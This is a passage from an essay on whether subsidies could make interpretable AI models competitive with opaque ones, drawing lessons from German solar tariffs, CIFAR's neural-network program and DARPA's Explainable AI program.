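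They also estimate that policies that enlarged the market, in Germany and elsewhere, caused about 60% of the fall. They assume that companies did half of the research and that market policies prompted all of that half, then add economies of scale and manufacturing experience. If company research had contributed nothing, which they consider unlikely, the policies would account for roughly a third of the fall. Even that may be too high, since it counts all the growth in factories as the result of policy, when some people would have bought panels without a subsidy.

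Gerarden's *Demanding Innovation* (2022) more directly estimates what would have happened without subsidies. It models 15 manufacturers that chose how much to produce and when to invest in more efficient panels. Without subsidies between 2010 and 2015, buyers would have installed 51% less solar capacity even if the technology had still improved. If manufacturers had also cut back on innovation, buyers would have installed 78% less, and panel prices would have fallen only about a third as far.

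The estimate for prices is partly speculative, as Gerarden acknowledges. He could measure improvements in efficiency, but these explain only 3% to 32% of the fall in production costs. He assumes that subsidies encouraged other cost reductions just as strongly. Innovation prompted by subsidies more than doubles their estimated economic benefits under that assumption, but adds only about 4% without it. The subsidies clearly increased the number of panels on roofs, but how much they accelerated innovation is less certain.

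### How much of this could happen in software

Software has no equivalent of the thousand-megawatt factory, since selling more copies of an interpretable model doesn't make the next one cheaper to train. Chips designed for weight-sparse models might be an exception, since they could become cheaper if companies made them in large numbers.

The solar research program is a closer comparison. If research accounts for 59% of the proportional fall in cost, it made panels about seven times cheaper over 32 years, while all causes together made them 27 times cheaper. Some of that research might not have happened without a growing market, so sevenfold may overstate what research alone would have achieved.

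Solar panel makers also borrowed from a richer industry, much as developers of interpretable models borrow from work on opaque ones. Until the mid-2000s, they mostly used silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry account for at most 23% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012.

The most important difference between solar and AI is that solar's main rival, coal power, barely got cheaper. Closing a tenfold cost gap in twenty years requires a gain of about 12% a year relative to the rival, and nearly all of solar's progress counted towards that. At the same relative rate, a fourfold gap between interpretable and opaque models would close in 12 years and a hundredfold gap in 40. That rate would be much harder to sustain in AI, where opaque models may become several times more efficient in a year.

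Germany's experience suggests that a temporary subsidy can close a tenfold gap if the competing technology is barely improving and the funder can spend as much as a large country spends on energy policy. Germany's €100 billion was about a thousand times IFP's estimate of yearly spending on research into AI misuse and misalignment. Other countries also subsidized solar, so the worldwide cost was higher.

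### Solar after the subsidies

In 2020, the energy company EnBW built Germany's first large solar plant that did not rely on guaranteed payments. Wirth puts the cost of power from new large plants at 4 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the rates Germany guarantees to new plants have fallen by 85–90% since 2000. Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) describes solar and wind as the cheapest ways to generate electricity, even with batteries included.

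Germany still supports solar. In 2025 it guaranteed new small rooftop systems up to 7.86 cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years. IEA PVPS, an international solar research program, reports that the government also auctioned support for another 8.8 gigawatts that year. PV Tech's *German solar PV generation up 10% year-on-year* (2026) cites an analysis that found planned changes to the law could make small rooftop systems less viable. So after a quarter of a century, solar power has become self-sustaining in part of its market.

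Solar power still needs support partly because solar plants all produce most of their power around midday, so the price they receive falls as more panels are built. Wirth cites a forecast that by 2026 solar power would earn slightly less than 80% of the average price of electricity. An interpretable AI model might not face this particular limit, because AI models don't all have to produce their output at the same time of day.

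Germany's policy did more for solar technology than for German manufacturers. A German company was the world's largest producer in 2007, but by 2023 China had more than 80% of capacity at every main stage of production. Gerarden estimates that German subsidies prompted innovation that increased panel sales between 2010 and 2015, and that 86% of the extra panels went to other countries. That is encouraging for a philanthropist who wants interpretable models used everywhere, but less so for a government that has to justify the cost to its own taxpayers.

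### Neural networks before 2012

Neural networks, now the basis of nearly all opaque models, were once the neglected technology. In 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started its Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception program. CIFAR (2024) says that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed it when most researchers doubted that neural networks would work.

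CIFAR's program cost roughly CA$1 million a year, according to *AI in Canada*, an online history. If that figure is right, CIFAR had spent about CA$8 million on it by 2012. That would have paid for meetings and a few research positions, but it could not have made neural networks as rewarding to work on as better-established methods.

In 2012, Hinton and two students entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs from 1,000 categories. Programs could make five guesses per photograph, and the network's guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Companies soon began hiring neural network researchers and funding the work themselves.

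This result depended on data and hardware that CIFAR had not paid for. The contest supplied 1.2 million labeled photographs, and the students trained their network on two graphics processors of the kind sold for video games. The network's basic design dated from the 1980s. Researchers had improved it since then, but nobody could have shown how well it worked without so much data and computing power.

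CIFAR's subsidy therefore helped to keep a small group of researchers working on neural networks until outside developments closed the gap. The 2012 economic model does not account for this, because in it a subsidy too small to redirect research has no lasting effect, and the lagging technology never benefits from unrelated progress in games.

Even the smaller claim, that CIFAR kept the field alive, is hard to prove. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2019) quotes Hinton as saying that without CIFAR "I would never have moved here". CIFAR, which has an interest in claiming credit, reports that he came to Canada in 1987, long before the 2004 program, partly because the institute offered him a fellowship. This shows that CIFAR influenced where Hinton worked, but he might have done the same research in another country, and Bengio might have continued in Montreal without the program.

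The case also doesn't show what happens when support ends, because it hasn't ended. CIFAR's page for the renamed program, *Learning in Machines & Brains*, lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025. Governments committed larger sums after the breakthrough. Design World's *Trudeau Looks to Make Canada 'World Leader' in AI Research* (2017) reports that the federal government and Ontario committed CA$90 million to AI research in Toronto that year, about 90 times the original program's yearly budget.

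Governments could still fail to pay what they had promised. In 2018, Ontario agreed to give CIFAR CA$4 million a year for five years, but Canadian Healthcare Technology reports that the province paid only the first installment. Neural networks had many other funders by then, but a small group that relied on one funder for its work on interpretable architectures might not survive such a cut.

CIFAR's program suggests a cheaper aim than tipping research, which is to keep a small group working until an outside development makes its approach competitive. Suppose it costs $10 million a year, including compute, to keep 20 researchers working on interpretable architectures, and there is a 5% chance of such a development each year. Over ten years, the funder would spend $100 million and have a 40% chance of seeing one. By the earlier estimate, training interpretable models until a fourfold compute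 gap closed would cost about $2.8 billion. The 5% and the team size are guesses, but a funder could afford this program even if it couldn't afford to tip research.

The outside development would also have to help interpretable models in particular, as would a chip that handled sparse weights efficiently or a rule that hospitals could use only models they could inspect. More data and faster chips helped neural networks overtake rival methods that could not use them as well, but these improvements now help opaque models at least as much as interpretable ones.

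### DARPA's Explainable AI program

DARPA's program was closer in subject to a subsidy for interpretable models. The agency began planning it in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) divided the work into two technical areas, systems that learn in an explainable way and the psychology of explanation. DARPA wanted teams to try their methods on problems in data analysis and autonomous systems.

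The teams could make their systems explainable in several ways. Some modified neural networks to learn features people could understand. Others built more structured models, such as causal models, which come closest to interpretability by design. A third approach was to keep the opaque model unchanged and fit a simpler model to its behavior. So only part of the money went to alternatives to opaque models, and much of the rest made opaque models easier to use.

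This was consistent with DARPA's goal. A program update (Gunning, 2017) lists questions that a user might ask an AI system, such as "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the goal as systems that users can understand and appropriately trust, as does the agency's retrospective (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). A team could meet this goal by explaining an opaque model well, without building an interpretable one that could compete in the market.

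Unsurprisingly, the main direction of AI research stayed the same. DARPA supported a limited group of teams, far short of the half of all research effort that the 2012 model requires, while the large laboratories rapidly expanded their work on opaque models.

Four years was also very short. If interpretable models had improved 20% faster than opaque ones every year, a remarkable pace, they could have closed a gap of about twofold in that time. If they had benefited from all the improvements in data but none of those in model design, they would have fallen a further 2.4-fold behind, at the rate Patel and Han's experiments imply.

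DARPA's program is weak evidence that tipping can't work, because it never tried to tip the field. It is better evidence about how to write grant rules. Researchers can reasonably spend a grant for "explainable" AI on explaining the models that already lead, so a funder who wants a rival architecture has to ask for one explicitly.

### The successes people remember

Solar power and neural networks are well known because they succeeded. Many governments and institutes have also supported technologies that failed and are rarely written about, and a fair estimate of what subsidies achieve would have to include them. If only one in 50 programs like CIFAR's led to a breakthrough, each breakthrough would cost CA$400 million rather than CA$8 million.

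Chance may also have played a large part in the successes. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that Kavlak and colleagues' method overlooks lucky encounters between people and events, and that solar power would probably still be expensive without them. If Green is right, another country could spend as much as Germany did on similar tariffs for another technology and achieve much less.

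Nuclear power shows that decades of experience and public support do not always make a technology cheap. It had been in commercial use since the 1950s, yet Wirth notes that Britain guaranteed the planned Hinkley Point C power station the equivalent of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, adjusted for inflation, for 35 years. In a 2018 German auction, solar plants accepted an average of 4.33 cents.

A subsidy's success is also hard to recognize while it is happening. *Economic impacts from the promotion of renewable energies* (Frondel, Ritter and Vance, 2009) criticized Germany's policy nine years after it began. In 2017, Andor and colleagues expected storing wind and solar power to remain unprofitable for decades, but by 2026 Fraunhofer ISE counted solar with batteries among the cheapest sources of electricity. The critics were right that the policy was expensive, but too pessimistic about the technology.

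Supporters of almost any struggling program could use that history to ask for another ten years of money. A funder of interpretable AI could guard against this by deciding at the start how quickly the compute multiple must fall for the program to continue. To learn how often such programs succeed, economists could check every research program an agency started in a given year, including the forgotten ones, to see which technologies were still attracting researchers ten years after the money ended.
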